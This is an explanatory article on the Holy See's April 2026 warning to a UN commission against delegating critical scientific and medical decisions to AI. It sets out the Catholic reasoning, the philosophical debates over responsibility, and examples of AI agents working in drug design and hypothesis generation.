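# The Holy See's April 2026 warning to the UN against delegating scientific decisions to AI

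## What did Archbishop Balestrero tell the UN, and in what setting?

In April 2026 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the United Nations in Geneva, warned a UN commission against delegating critical scientific decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). He is deeply concerned about such delegation, above all in medicine, health and bioethics. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church. It conducts diplomacy in its own name and is distinct from Vatican City State, the territory in Rome that it governs.

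The commission was almost certainly the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an advisory body that meets annually in Geneva. The Holy See's delegation has no vote on it. The 2026 session ran from 20 to 24 April, and its main theme was science, technology and innovation in the age of AI.

This account of the warning summarises Balestrero's position without quoting him. It covers what he objected to, which fields worried him most and how strongly he felt. His reasons, any safeguards he asked for and anything he welcomed in AI are unknown. On 7 May, a Holy See delegate in New York began by saying it was important to recognise technical progress and "the many possibilities it presents", then turned to the risks. Balestrero may well have begun the same way, but that is a guess based on diplomatic habit.

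On 14 April 2026, six days before the Geneva session opened, the Holy See's New York mission issued a separate statement that is easy to mistake for this one. In it, the Holy See (2026) addressed a UN discussion on population, technology and research, and asked how innovation could "genuinely serve the humanity". The statement covered technology alongside ageing, falling fertility and migration.

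### The Holy See's observer in Geneva

The Holy See has never been a UN member, but it has been a permanent observer since 1964, so its delegates may attend and speak at UN meetings but not vote. Under General Assembly resolution 58/314 of July 2004, they may take part in the Assembly's general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate their communications as official documents and co-sponsor drafts that mention the Holy See. They may not put forward candidates for UN posts. In the CSTD, the Holy See may likewise speak but not vote.

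The CSTD's own papers use "observer" in a wider sense. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects 43 states to the commission, and any other state that attends is an observer for the week. Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya spoke as observers in April 2026.

Balestrero is an apostolic nuncio, the papal equivalent of an ambassador, and held that post in Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo before moving to Geneva in 2023. When Pope Leo XIV received him in June 2026, the Holy See Press Office listed him in *Audiences, 26.06.2026* (2026) as permanent observer to the UN office and specialised agencies in Geneva and to the World Trade Organization, and as representative to the International Organization for Migration. The specialised agencies include the World Health Organization, so Balestrero, who warned about AI in medicine, also follows global health policy for the Vatican.

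The mission had dealt with AI before. In an interview with the National Catholic Register, *From AI to Outer Space*, the Geneva observer said that the mission's work on AI covers labour, health, peace and human rights. He also noted that nearby institutions, including CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, use AI in research. He said the mission was the first in Geneva to organise a colloquium on AI. The speakers included Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI and sat on a UN advisory body on the subject.

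### The commission and its 2026 session

The CSTD dates from 1992. It advises the General Assembly on science and technology through analysis and policy recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development*. It reports to the Economic and Social Council, and UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) has run its secretariat since 1993. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session* (2026) describes the commission as a forum for planning, sharing experience and drawing attention to disruptive technologies. The commission does not negotiate treaties. A session usually produces two draft resolutions, which the Council may then adopt, and the 2026 session produced two.

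Delegates had to attend in person at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. On 6 May, the session's chair, speaking for the CSTD (2026), told a UN forum in New York that the session had over 700 registered participants from 95 countries.

The debate on AI ran from 3 to 6 p.m. on Monday 20 April. CSTD's concept note for it, *Science, Technology and Innovation in the Age of AI* (2026), argues that innovation policy must adapt because AI is transforming research and development. The note frames the subject in economic terms, tying it to the ninth of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which concerns industry and innovation. The panellists were Amir Lebdioui, who directs a centre on technology and industrialisation at Oxford; Alice Abreu, an emerita professor in Rio de Janeiro and a member of the commission's Gender Advisory Board; and Kenny Shui of the Our Hong Kong Foundation,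 a policy institute.

UNCTAD had opened the session that morning with a speech on who benefits and who is left behind when technology advances rapidly. This was the pressing question for many of the delegations because their countries lack the computing power, data and trained staff to use AI at all.

UNCTAD asked how AI's benefits could reach more people, while Balestrero asked who decides once AI is in use. Countries would still face his question after closing the AI gap. The two concerns can also conflict. A health ministry with too few doctors has the most to gain from diagnostic software but the fewest people able to check its conclusions.

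### What the record shows

The evidence that Balestrero spoke at the CSTD session is strong but indirect. The month, city and subject all fit. He is accredited in Geneva, not in New York, where most other UN commissions concerned with technology meet. He had also addressed the CSTD at least twice before.

The official record does not confirm that Archbishop Balestrero spoke. The CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026) names the speakers in each debate, and the Holy See is not listed for the discussion on AI, the next day's debate on digital development, the ministerial round table, or the discussions of data governance and technical cooperation.

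The commission's report does record delegations of the Holy See's rank. It lists an intervention at the round table by the State of Palestine, which like the Holy See is a non-member observer state at the UN, and it names private associations that took the floor. If Balestrero had spoken from the floor in one of the main debates, the report should show it.

The best explanation for the omission is that the statement was submitted in writing, since the report lists speakers but not texts that delegations handed in. The Holy See had submitted a text to the same commission before. *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to WSIS outcomes* (Balestrero, 2024) was addressed to a preparatory panel of the CSTD in October 2024, and UNCTAD published it on its website as a statement "submitted by" the Holy See. That statement may also have been read aloud, but the phrase shows that texts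 reached the commission's website as submissions.

There are two other possible explanations. The commission's staff may have left a speaker out by mistake, or Balestrero may have spoken in a part of the meeting for which the report doesn't list speakers from the floor. One such part was a consultation on 21 April about a UN plan for digital cooperation, for which the report names only the two organisations that presented. A warning about medicine and bioethics would have been out of place there. The commission's secretariat holds the list of participants, and the commission refers readers to the session's webpage for a list of speakers. Those lists could settle whether the Holy See attended and spoke. Until someone checks them, the safest description is that Balestrero addressed the warning to the commission, probably in writing.

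The uncertainty affects how many delegates noticed the warning at the time, but it has little bearing on the warning's standing as Holy See policy, because a nuncio's written statement commits his government as much as a speech does. UNCTAD takes no responsibility for such texts. The cover pages of Balestrero's earlier statements carry a disclaimer that the views are the contributor's own and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN.

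### A change of subject since 2025

A year earlier, Balestrero had addressed the same commission about the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two stages, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, which set goals for spreading access to digital technology. The CSTD tracks progress towards those goals every year. *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (Balestrero, 2025), a statement to the session of 7–11 April, addressed in particular the twenty-year review of the summit process that governments were then preparing. Balestrero's October 2024 submission fell under the same agenda item.

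The General Assembly adopted the outcome of the review on 17 December 2025, and by April 2026 the CSTD had turned to carrying it out. The commission had also chosen AI in science as its priority theme, under a separate agenda item. The 2026 warning fits that item far better than the one on the information society. The Holy See's subject before the commission thus moved from digital development in general to one particular use of AI. Some of this shift surely reflects the agenda, since delegations speak to the theme in front of them. But the theme did not require this emphasis, because a delegation could have spoken about AI and science and mentioned only funding, training and access, the topics suggested in the concept note.

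### Four levels of handing over a decision

What the warning opposes depends on the meaning of "delegating". From here on, delegation means letting an AI system's output settle a question without a person judging it independently. In decision support, AI informs a person who still makes the decision. Arrangements range from a program that displays a graph to a machine that nobody supervises. The table sorts them into four levels, using one example from medicine, the dosing of insulin for a patient with diabetes, and one from research, the choice of which chemical compounds a laboratory should test as possible drugs.

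| Level | Insulin dosing | Choosing compounds to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI informs | Software forecasts the patient's blood sugar; a doctor works out the dose | Software predicts how each compound will behave; a chemist draws up the list |
| 2. AI proposes and a person approves | Software recommends a dose; a nurse confirms it before the patient receives it | Software draws up the list; the chemist signs it off |
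| 3. AI acts and a person may intervene | A pump adjusts the dose by itself; the patient or a nurse can override it | A robotic laboratory starts on its own list; the chemist can halt the run |
| 4. AI acts alone | The pump adjusts the dose and nobody is in a position to override it | The laboratory picks, tests and discards compounds, and people see only the results |

The fourth level is clearly delegation, so the warning must cover it if it covers anything. The third level comes close because, although a person can step in, the machine's choice stands without anyone having judged it whenever nobody does. How close it comes depends largely on whether the supervisor is watching, understands what the system is doing and has time to react.

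At the second level, the formal arrangement is a poor guide to who decides in practice. Suppose a pharmacist must approve each prescription that a program drafts. If the pharmacist reads the patient's notes and would notice a wrong dose, the pharmacist is still making the decision. If two hundred drafts arrive in an hour and the pharmacist approves them all, the program has made the decisions. The same can start to happen at the first level, when a doctor habitually follows a forecast without asking whether it fits the patient. The level describes who is formally in charge, but delegation depends on whether a person exercises judgement. The person in charge often does, but a rule that sets only the level may not prevent delegation.

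It is unclear from the summary of Balestrero's warning at which level the concern begins. The word "critical" adds to the uncertainty, because it could describe a decision with grave consequences if it goes wrong or one on which the rest of an inquiry depends. Insulin dosing is critical in the first sense, since a large error can kill, yet patients with automatic pumps already leave it to a machine many times a day. Deciding which measurements to exclude from a drug trial looks like clerical work and puts nobody in immediate danger, but it can determine whether the drug appears to work. The first sense would extend the warning to a good deal of ordinary medical automation, and the second to much of the daily work of research.

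"Scientific decision-making" is also an odd heading for bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. When a hospital committee considers whether to withdraw life support, or a review board considers whether a trial may enrol children, scientific evidence informs the decision but cannot settle it. The inclusion of bioethics on the list suggests that Balestrero was worried about more than machine errors, which a more accurate system would remove. The Holy See's basis for objecting even to a perfectly accurate system is Catholic teaching about the human person.

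The April warning can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the Holy See objects to AI that acts on grave matters at the third and fourth levels, with people at the margin or absent. On the broad reading, it objects wherever human judgement has become a formality, even if a person signs every decision. The Holy See's New York statement of 7 May favours the broad reading, because it repeats the advice that users of AI should be "careful not to become overly dependent on them for decision-making", and people can depend too much even on a tool that only informs them. But that statement was written for a different meeting, so it cannot settle what the April warning meant.

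Diplomats use "deep concern" to express disapproval and ask for attention, but not to call for a ban. A hospital or laboratory that wanted to heed the warning would still have to choose between the narrow and broad readings. The narrow reading would require only that a doctor or scientist approve the system's action beforehand, while the broad one would also require that this person have the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

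## Why does the Catholic Church say such decisions must stay with people?

The Church teaches that a decision about someone's life or health is a moral act, and that only a person can perform such an act and be responsible for it. On this view, an AI system does not understand what is at stake for the patient, even if it calculates better than any doctor, and blaming or punishing it would make no sense.

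Balestrero's own reasons in April 2026 are unknown, so this section draws the argument from texts the Holy See had already published. The most important is *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence that the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education wrote in January 2025. Holy See diplomats clearly work from this note. Their advice against over-dependence, given in New York on 7 May 2026, follows paragraph 46 almost word for word. In later remarks reported by the Jordanian Catholic news site Abouna, Balestrero argued that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents", which is the wording of paragraph 44.

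Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter of papal teaching, came too late to be a source for the April warning. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) announced its release on 25 May, a month after the Geneva session. The encyclical develops a position the Church already held.

### Choosing and deciding

AI researchers often call a machine intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. A machine passes the Turing test, for example, if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's. The Vatican thinks this leaves out most of what intelligence means in people, who learn through their bodies, their relationships and experiences such as illness. It says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

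In the same note, the Vatican accepts that AI can outdo people at data analysis, image recognition and medical diagnosis, so its complaint is not about poor performance. A program might find tumours more reliably than any radiologist without understanding what a tumour means to the patient.

Paragraph 39 moves from understanding to morality. The Vatican defines a moral agent as one who makes decisions freely and accepts their consequences. In its view, only human beings qualify, because only they can listen to their conscience and look for the good in a particular situation.

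Pope Francis had made a similar argument in June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, a group of leading industrial democracies. In *An exciting and fearsome tool* (2024), he distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine chooses when it picks one of several options by a fixed criterion or a statistical inference. People do that too, but they can also decide "in their hearts". Suppose a program ranks three cancer treatments by expected survival. Whether four more months are worth the side effects depends on what the patient wants to do with them, which the ranking leaves out unless someone has built it in. Francis therefore asked governments to protect "a space for proper human control" over programs' choices, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2024).

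Balestrero had already used this reasoning at a UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons during Francis's papacy, where he argued that no set of algorithms could replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, according to Fox News. He was probably thinking along the same lines when he later spoke about medicine and science.

The note is more practical about responsibility. Neural networks, the layered programs behind most current AI, often reach their answers in ways nobody can reconstruct, which makes it hard to say who is at fault when an answer does harm. The Vatican wants people who use AI to make decisions to remain ultimately responsible for them, with someone accountable at every stage. It also holds users responsible for "the power they have delegated" when they follow a system's results, and says they should avoid depending on the system too much.

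### Decisions about patients

Paragraph 74 of the note states that decisions about a patient's treatment, and the weight of responsibility that comes with them, "should never be delegated to AI". The Vatican bases this rule on the duties of doctors, who must use all their skill and intelligence to reach well-reasoned and ethical choices, respect the patient's dignity and obtain informed consent. A doctor who passes on a program's decision without thinking about it has not fulfilled those duties, even if the decision is right.

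In paragraph 73, the Vatican separately argues that illness isolates people, and that patients who deal only with a machine lose a human relationship when they most need one. This is an objection to replacing doctors and nurses, and it would apply even to a machine that made no decisions, such as a chatbot that kept patients company. The Vatican also rejects using AI to ration treatment mainly by cost or efficiency. But it welcomes AI that helps with diagnosis, offers new treatments or brings good care to isolated or marginalised people.

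In November 2025 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, and the International Federation of Catholic Medical Associations held a congress in Rome on AI and medicine. Leo XIV's message to the congress, *Messaggio del Santo Padre Leone XIV ai partecipanti al Congresso Internazionale* (2025), relied mostly on the argument about relationships. He wrote that medical work "can never be reduced merely to solving a problem" and that devices must not come between patients and the people who care for them. He also acknowledged that technology had brought significant benefits to medicine.

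The Vatican's *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025) repeats the rule against delegating treatment decisions and adds that AI must remain subordinate to the doctor's clinical reasoning. It warns doctors against being "hypnotized" by impressive results. It also says they should be able to explain how a system reaches its recommendations, because a doctor who cannot do so may lose skills and start to hand over responsibility along with the work. Before April 2026, this was the closest the Church had come to the broad reading of Balestrero's warning, under which a human signature is not enough.

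### The argument step by step

None of these texts sets out the case as a formal argument. Put together, they support the following one.

1. AI systems process data without understanding what the results mean for anyone.
2. Moral judgement requires conscience, freedom and recognition of the other as a person, and calculation cannot supply these.
3. Only persons, therefore, are moral agents who can answer for what they decide.
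4. Decisions about a patient's treatment are moral as well as technical, because they affect the life and dignity of a particular person.
5. Whoever makes a moral decision about someone must be able to judge it morally and answer for it.
6. Therefore a person must make decisions about treatment, and nobody should delegate them to AI.

The argument depends heavily on premise 5, although the Church never states it in quite this form. Without it, someone could accept that machines are not moral agents and still let them decide, as people let a coin toss settle who goes first. The warning about over-reliance extends the conclusion to doctors who approve a program's decisions without judging them.

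The argument fits medicine better than it fits science. When software chooses which compounds a laboratory should test, no patient's dignity is at stake, and a bad choice mostly wastes money and time. Excluding data from a drug trial is different, since patients may later take the drug. *Antiqua et nova* bans delegating treatment decisions but contains no similar ban for scientific ones. Balestrero's reference to "critical scientific decision-making" therefore either extends the Church's position or covers only research decisions that directly affect people, and the second reading is easier to defend.

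### What the encyclical added

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) largely repeats the earlier note's points about AI's lack of understanding. He writes that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence, often faster than people can perform them, but have no moral conscience and bear no responsibility for consequences. He is more specific than the note about how people come to depend on these systems. Answers arrive with little effort and look objective, so users stop exercising their own judgement and forget that the system reflects the assumptions of those who designed and trained it.

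Leo also gives a fuller account of responsibility than *Antiqua et nova*, which is mainly about who should decide. In paragraph 105, accountability means being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and, when necessary, challenge it and repair the harm. This gives the people affected a larger role, since Leo asks whether someone harmed by a decision can find out who made it and contest it.

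Leo also argues that AI is not morally neutral, because every system embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise. If a hospital program ranks patients by how quickly a bed will become free, for example, its designers have made a moral decision before any doctor sees the list. A doctor who carefully reviews each ranking may never notice that decision, so keeping a person at the end of the process is not enough. Leo applies the same point to alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values. He considers a more moral AI inadequate if only a few people determine its morality.

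The encyclical's strictest rule is in paragraph 198, where Leo forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He also rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents" that could tell right from wrong more consistently than people. The rule comes from a passage on war, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a ruling on hospitals, but his reason, that moral judgement involves conscience and personal responsibility, is general. Irreversibility would also be a more workable test than the word "critical" in Balestrero's warning, because it would cover amputating a leg but not adjusting a dose that a nurse can change an hour later. Leo still thinks it important to build values and sound judgement into AI as far as possible.

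Leo asks scientists, investors and academic authorities to look beyond their own sector. People who don't may believe their work is morally neutral while it contributes to projects they would reject. His request concerns the purposes of research and does not bar the use of a machine to choose the next experiment.

At the launch of the encyclical, Cardinal Pietro Parolin (2026), the Vatican's secretary of state, gave one reason for urgency in *Discorso di apertura*: technical power is growing so fast that it may outrun the ability of institutions, and even of individual conscience, to direct it. In August, Leo told an audience of public administration specialists that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" and called this a serious problem, as Hale (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments*. A month later, in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy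 of Sciences*, Leo XIV (2026) said he hoped AI would improve the diagnosis and treatment of disease, and he said that responsibility must grow along with scientific power.

### Leo's five points of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Leo addressed a group of AI scientists and Vatican officials. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and the participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to the Catholic Culture report *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, made five points:

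1. The future of AI depends on human choices, which include rejecting some uses of it.
2. Machines are tools and not persons, and giving them rights or legal personhood would risk obscuring human responsibility.
3. People must never delegate certain decisions.
4. AI must serve the common good, and its benefits must reach those most in need.
5. The principles are largely known, and the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

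The third point is the closest to Balestrero's warning, but its details are less strict than its opening. The English text, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) after attending the meeting, requires "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of decisions that affect life, freedom and the use of force. Overseeing a decision is less than making it. For example, a nurse who can override an insulin pump oversees its doses without setting them. The Italian version has *controllo*, which can mean either control or checking, so it doesn't settle whether people must make these decisions or only oversee them. Leo's examples were target lists and border databases, and he did not mention hospitals. *Antiqua et nova* offers more support than this speech for keeping doctors in charge of every treatment decision.

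Leo called the lack of institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge, and the Associated Press opened with this point in its report *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The emphasis had moved from the conscience of the individual doctor or official towards standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm.

### How much of this depends on faith?

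The Church's argument depends less on religious belief than one might expect. An atheist can accept that present AI systems cannot bear blame, that treatment decisions involve values, and that patients deserve someone who will answer for those decisions. The Church grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his image, but a non-believer can reach a similar conclusion through human rights. The Vatican describes human rights as a point of convergence with people outside the Church.

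Faith matters most to the argument in two places. The first is the claim that machines will never become moral agents. In Catholic teaching, intellect and free will belong to the soul, and no advance in engineering could give a program a soul. Someone making a secular version of the argument can only claim that today's systems lack moral agency, and would need to revisit that claim as the systems change. The Vatican takes something like this more modest position when it writes in the note that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", but a few paragraphs later it rules out moral agency for machines without qualification.

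The second is the strength of the prohibition. If dignity comes from God and is inviolable, no gain in efficiency can justify violating it. Someone who values dignity for other reasons might still weigh it against lives saved. The word "never" in paragraph 74 is therefore much easier to defend on the religious view.

Other parts of the case are openly religious. The congress organisers described the patient as "a mystery revealing the Christ Himself". A secular reader can accept the practical advice to give patients time and attention without accepting the theology.

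The claim that AI doesn't understand what it produces is open to dispute, though it looks like the least religious part of the argument. Functionalist philosophers hold that mental states are defined by what they do, so a machine that could explain, apply and correct what it had learned might count as understanding it. Leo XIV also makes the claim harder to defend by writing in paragraph 98 that the internal representations of AI systems are at present unknown. In the next paragraph, he writes that these systems do not understand what they produce. He can be confident of this only if understanding requires something that no internal mechanism could provide, such as a body or a spiritual life. He appears to believe that it does, but a reader who doesn't will regard the question as unsettled.

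### Does understanding matter if the machine is right?

If patients need competence, it seems irrelevant whether the source of a diagnosis understands illness. Most patients would rather have a correct diagnosis from a machine with no understanding than a wrong one from a wise and sympathetic doctor. Nobody objects to using a thermometer because it lacks an understanding of fever.

This objection succeeds for purely technical questions, and the Church has little reason to resist it, because it already accepts that AI can surpass people at diagnosis. Its reply is that a system can be good at a task only relative to a goal, and people have to set the goal. A treatment that maximises survival may be a poor choice for a violinist if it destroys the feeling in her fingers. A doctor who knows what music means to her can see that the usual goal is wrong for her.

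A defender of AI could answer that the violinist should tell the system about her hands. It could then take them into account, and might do so more reliably than a tired doctor. This is a good answer when patients know what they want and can express it. Many don't, at least at first, and work out their priorities by talking to someone. A conversational AI may help with that too. But the patient would then be the one deciding, so the Church's rule still holds in a slightly different form, in which the decision stays with a person but not necessarily with the doctor.

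### The cost of refusing a more accurate system

The hardest objection for the Church is that its rule could kill people. Suppose a program decides whether each of 10,000 patients needs urgent surgery and gets 300 of them wrong. A surgeon then reviews every case and overrules the program 400 times. If 250 of those changes correct an error and 150 introduce a new one, the number of wrong decisions falls to 200. If only 150 correct an error and 250 introduce one, it rises to 400, which is 100 more than the program made alone. If the surgeon never overrules the program, the number stays at 300. Human review therefore improves the results only if people know when to disagree with the program, and we need evidence to tell whether they do.

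One possible reply from the Church is that averages hide who is harmed by the errors. The Vatican warns that systematic errors in AI can multiply into social inequality. A program used in fifty hospitals may fail the same kind of patient in all of them, whereas fifty surgeons would make different mistakes. This is a reason to test the program carefully, however, and it no longer applies if the program proves more accurate for every group.

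Another reply is that people are owed some things regardless of the results. Few would accept a criminal court in which a machine passed sentence without a judge hearing the defendant, even if it convicted fewer innocent people. The comparison has some force for medical decisions that depend on values. It is weaker for other medical decisions, because patients go to hospital mainly to get better, and having a human make the decision does little for a patient who dies of an avoidable error.

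Leo XIV gives a third reply, defending slower adoption of AI as "responsible care for the human family". Caution makes sense while nobody knows how well a system works. Once good evidence shows that it saves lives, delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify than the victims of a faulty machine.

The Church's concern for the poor makes the problem harder. Leo writes in paragraph 161 that some parts of the world lack the basic equipment to save millions of lives and that justice requires access to care. In a district with one doctor for 50,000 people, requiring a doctor to decide every treatment will leave many patients untreated. Neither the encyclical nor the earlier note offers a way to rank access to care against the requirement that people make the decisions.

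Read literally, paragraph 74 would also forbid the automatic insulin pump. The Vatican is unlikely to have intended that. A more sensible reading is that the patient and doctor make the decision when they choose the pump and set its limits, and the pump carries it out. But a hospital could likewise claim that it made one decision, to install a program, and that the program only carries it out on each patient. The pump seems acceptable because its task is narrow, the patient agreed to it and somebody can correct a mistake. Those conditions are probably a better boundary than a ban on all delegation, and they would allow more automation than the Vatican's wording does.

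### Who answers when a machine causes harm?

The Church's concern about accountability has a close parallel in secular philosophy. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, but a machine that keeps learning in use may end up following rules that neither its maker nor its operator chose. Matthias concluded that neither person could fairly be blamed for what such a machine does. He argued that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

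Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, the programmers can point out that they warned the army it might act unpredictably, and the commander did not select the target. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

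Daniel Tigard denied the premise in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that responsibility is a flexible practice with several parts, including demanding reasons from people, judging their conduct and imposing sanctions. If one part fails, the others remain. On this view, designers and users may still have to explain what a system did, pay for the damage and change the system, even if nobody foresaw the error.

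Tigard's argument is stronger in the case of medicine. Suppose a program sends home a patient with a blood infection, and the patient dies. The company chose the training data, the hospital decided to buy the program and set the threshold for admission, and a doctor may have ignored obvious symptoms. Each can be held responsible for their own decisions. The law can also assign liability in advance to someone who is not at fault, as it often does when it makes employers liable for what their staff do. Sparrow's argument about weapons is also hard to apply to medicine, because patients, unlike the targets of weapons, can consent to a machine's risks.

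The Church's texts are closer to Tigard's view on this point than its rhetoric suggests. The Vatican congress statement distinguishes errors caused by a doctor's misuse of a system from those for which the hospital that manages it or the company that made it is responsible. *Antiqua et nova* likewise holds users responsible for the power they delegate. Both assume that someone can still be held responsible after a person delegates a decision. A responsibility gap therefore cannot be the reason to ban delegation, though it is a good reason to decide beforehand who will be liable.

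In the case of the patient with the blood infection, several people can answer for the program, but perhaps nobody considered whether this patient should go home. If patients are owed that consideration, compensation does not replace it. Tigard's argument does not refute this part of the Church's case, which rests on a moral claim about what patients are owed, not on the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

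Lawmakers could try to close the gap by giving AI legal personhood, which would make the machine itself liable. Leo XIV opposes this on the grounds that people who suffer harm would then have to deal with an entity without a face. Another, more practical worry is that a company could put its riskiest products in the name of a legal person with no money.

### Trust in instruments and experts

People already rely on much that they cannot check. A family doctor accepts a laboratory's blood count without repeating the test, and a biologist may sign a paper whose statistics only a colleague understands. Patients routinely let surgeons make decisions that the patients could not judge. If such reliance is acceptable, singling out AI looks like prejudice.

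One difference is that a doctor combines a blood count with everything else known about the patient, whereas a program that recommends surgery has already combined the information. A doctor who accepts the program's recommendation therefore gives up much more of the decision. Human experts also give complete recommendations, but a patient can ask a surgeon for reasons, seek a second opinion and complain to a professional body that can end the surgeon's career. The congress organisers are trying to preserve similar checks by demanding that doctors question AI recommendations "from outside".

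The demand that doctors understand how a recommendation came about is harder to justify. Experienced clinicians often sense that a patient is seriously ill before they can say why, and doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing exactly how they work. They trusted the drugs because of long experience, controlled trials and careful monitoring. Doctors could come to trust a program in the same way. They would need to know how often it fails and with which patients, but could leave its inner workings to specialists.

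That kind of trust depends on someone collecting and publishing the failures and having the authority to withdraw a bad system. Medicine built such arrangements for drugs over many decades, often after disasters. The arrangements for AI are newer and less complete, so Leo XIV's call for independent oversight matters more in practice than his claims about what machines can understand. A doctor who defers to a well-monitored program is much like one who defers to a good laboratory, as long as the question is technical and the doctor still asks what the patient wants.

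## How much scientific decision-making is AI already doing?

By the end of 2026, AI was making many of the decisions inside research projects, including which molecules to make, which results looked unusual and what to test next. It sometimes worked for a day or more without anyone approving each step. People still usually picked the problem, paid for the work and decided whether to publish it.

The table applies the four levels of delegation to seven decisions that most research involves. The levels shown reflect the best-documented systems, and an ordinary laboratory probably delegates less.

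| Decision | What AI does at the end of 2026 | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask | Searches the literature and suggests gaps; people set the goal | 1 |
| Which hypothesis to pursue | Generates and ranks hypotheses; people usually pick from the list | 2, sometimes 3 |
| How to design the experiment | Writes protocols, designs molecules and selects the next test | 2 or 3 |
| When to stop | Drops or extends lines of work within limits that people set | 3 |
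| How to read the data | Processes measurements and proposes an interpretation | 2 or 3 |
| What to publish | Drafts papers and figures; people decide whether to submit them | 2 |
| What to fund | Screens some proposals; people award the money | 1 or 2 |

Many of these systems are AI agents, which work toward a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as databases and other programs.

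### One drug-design project, decision by decision

In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. It reports the results of a project in protein design, an early stage of drug development, in which two models designed small proteins meant to attach to larger target proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a target and blocking or activating it.

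Anthropic's staff chose the research question and the 16 targets, most of which researchers often use to compare design methods. One was TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. The staff also wrote instructions of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novella.

Claude then chose which part of each target to aim at, which is the closest thing to a hypothesis in this kind of work. It designed the proteins with specialised programs already used in the field and picked the candidates most likely to succeed. Staff approved requests for network access and kept the computers running but gave no further scientific guidance, so this part of the project was at level 3.

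People and Claude shared the decision about when to stop. The staff allowed 48 hours for a session covering all the targets and 24 hours for a session on a single target, and asked for 30 designs per target. Within those limits, Claude decided how long to keep improving each design.

Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound to their targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets in the published results. The success rate ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project. Anthropic chose to leave out the sixteenth target because its protein clumped together and the tests were inconclusive. That is a sensible reason, but leaving out a target can change how successful a project looks.

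Anthropic also paid for the project and decided what to publish. It released its failures as well as its successes. The failures included 90 designs for one bacterial protein; tests confirmed none of them as binders. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Claude to scientists, but they are more credible because outsiders did the measuring.

Almost three-quarters of Claude's designs failed, but the failures hurt nobody because each design had to pass a laboratory test before it could reach a patient. Claude could be wrong most of the time and still be very useful. But binding is only the first step towards a drug, and a mistake in a later decision, such as the dose for a human trial, could injure someone before anyone noticed. If Balestrero used "critical" to mean dangerous, little of this project would qualify.

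### Choosing hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist leaves more of the decisions to people. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), a scientist sets a research goal, and a group of AI agents generates and criticises hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and refines them. The system helped to identify existing drugs and drug combinations that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and laboratory tests on cells supported these suggestions.

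The tournament ranks ideas by how good they look to other AI agents, which is weak evidence that they are true. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis for a scientific discovery when it is only ready to be tested. The leukaemia results are stronger evidence than a ranking because they come from experiments, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

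Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also interprets experiments and revises its hypotheses. Its developers set it to work on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris and suggested drugs that might do so. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. It identified ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, and another compound, KL001, as candidates. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) counts Robin among the systems that accept a result only after a laboratory test confirms it.

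A few systems make the final choice of hypothesis themselves. In TianJi, which studies the atmosphere, "researcher" agents debate possible explanations and a "chief scientist" agent then selects one to test, without needing a person's approval (*TianJi*, 2026).

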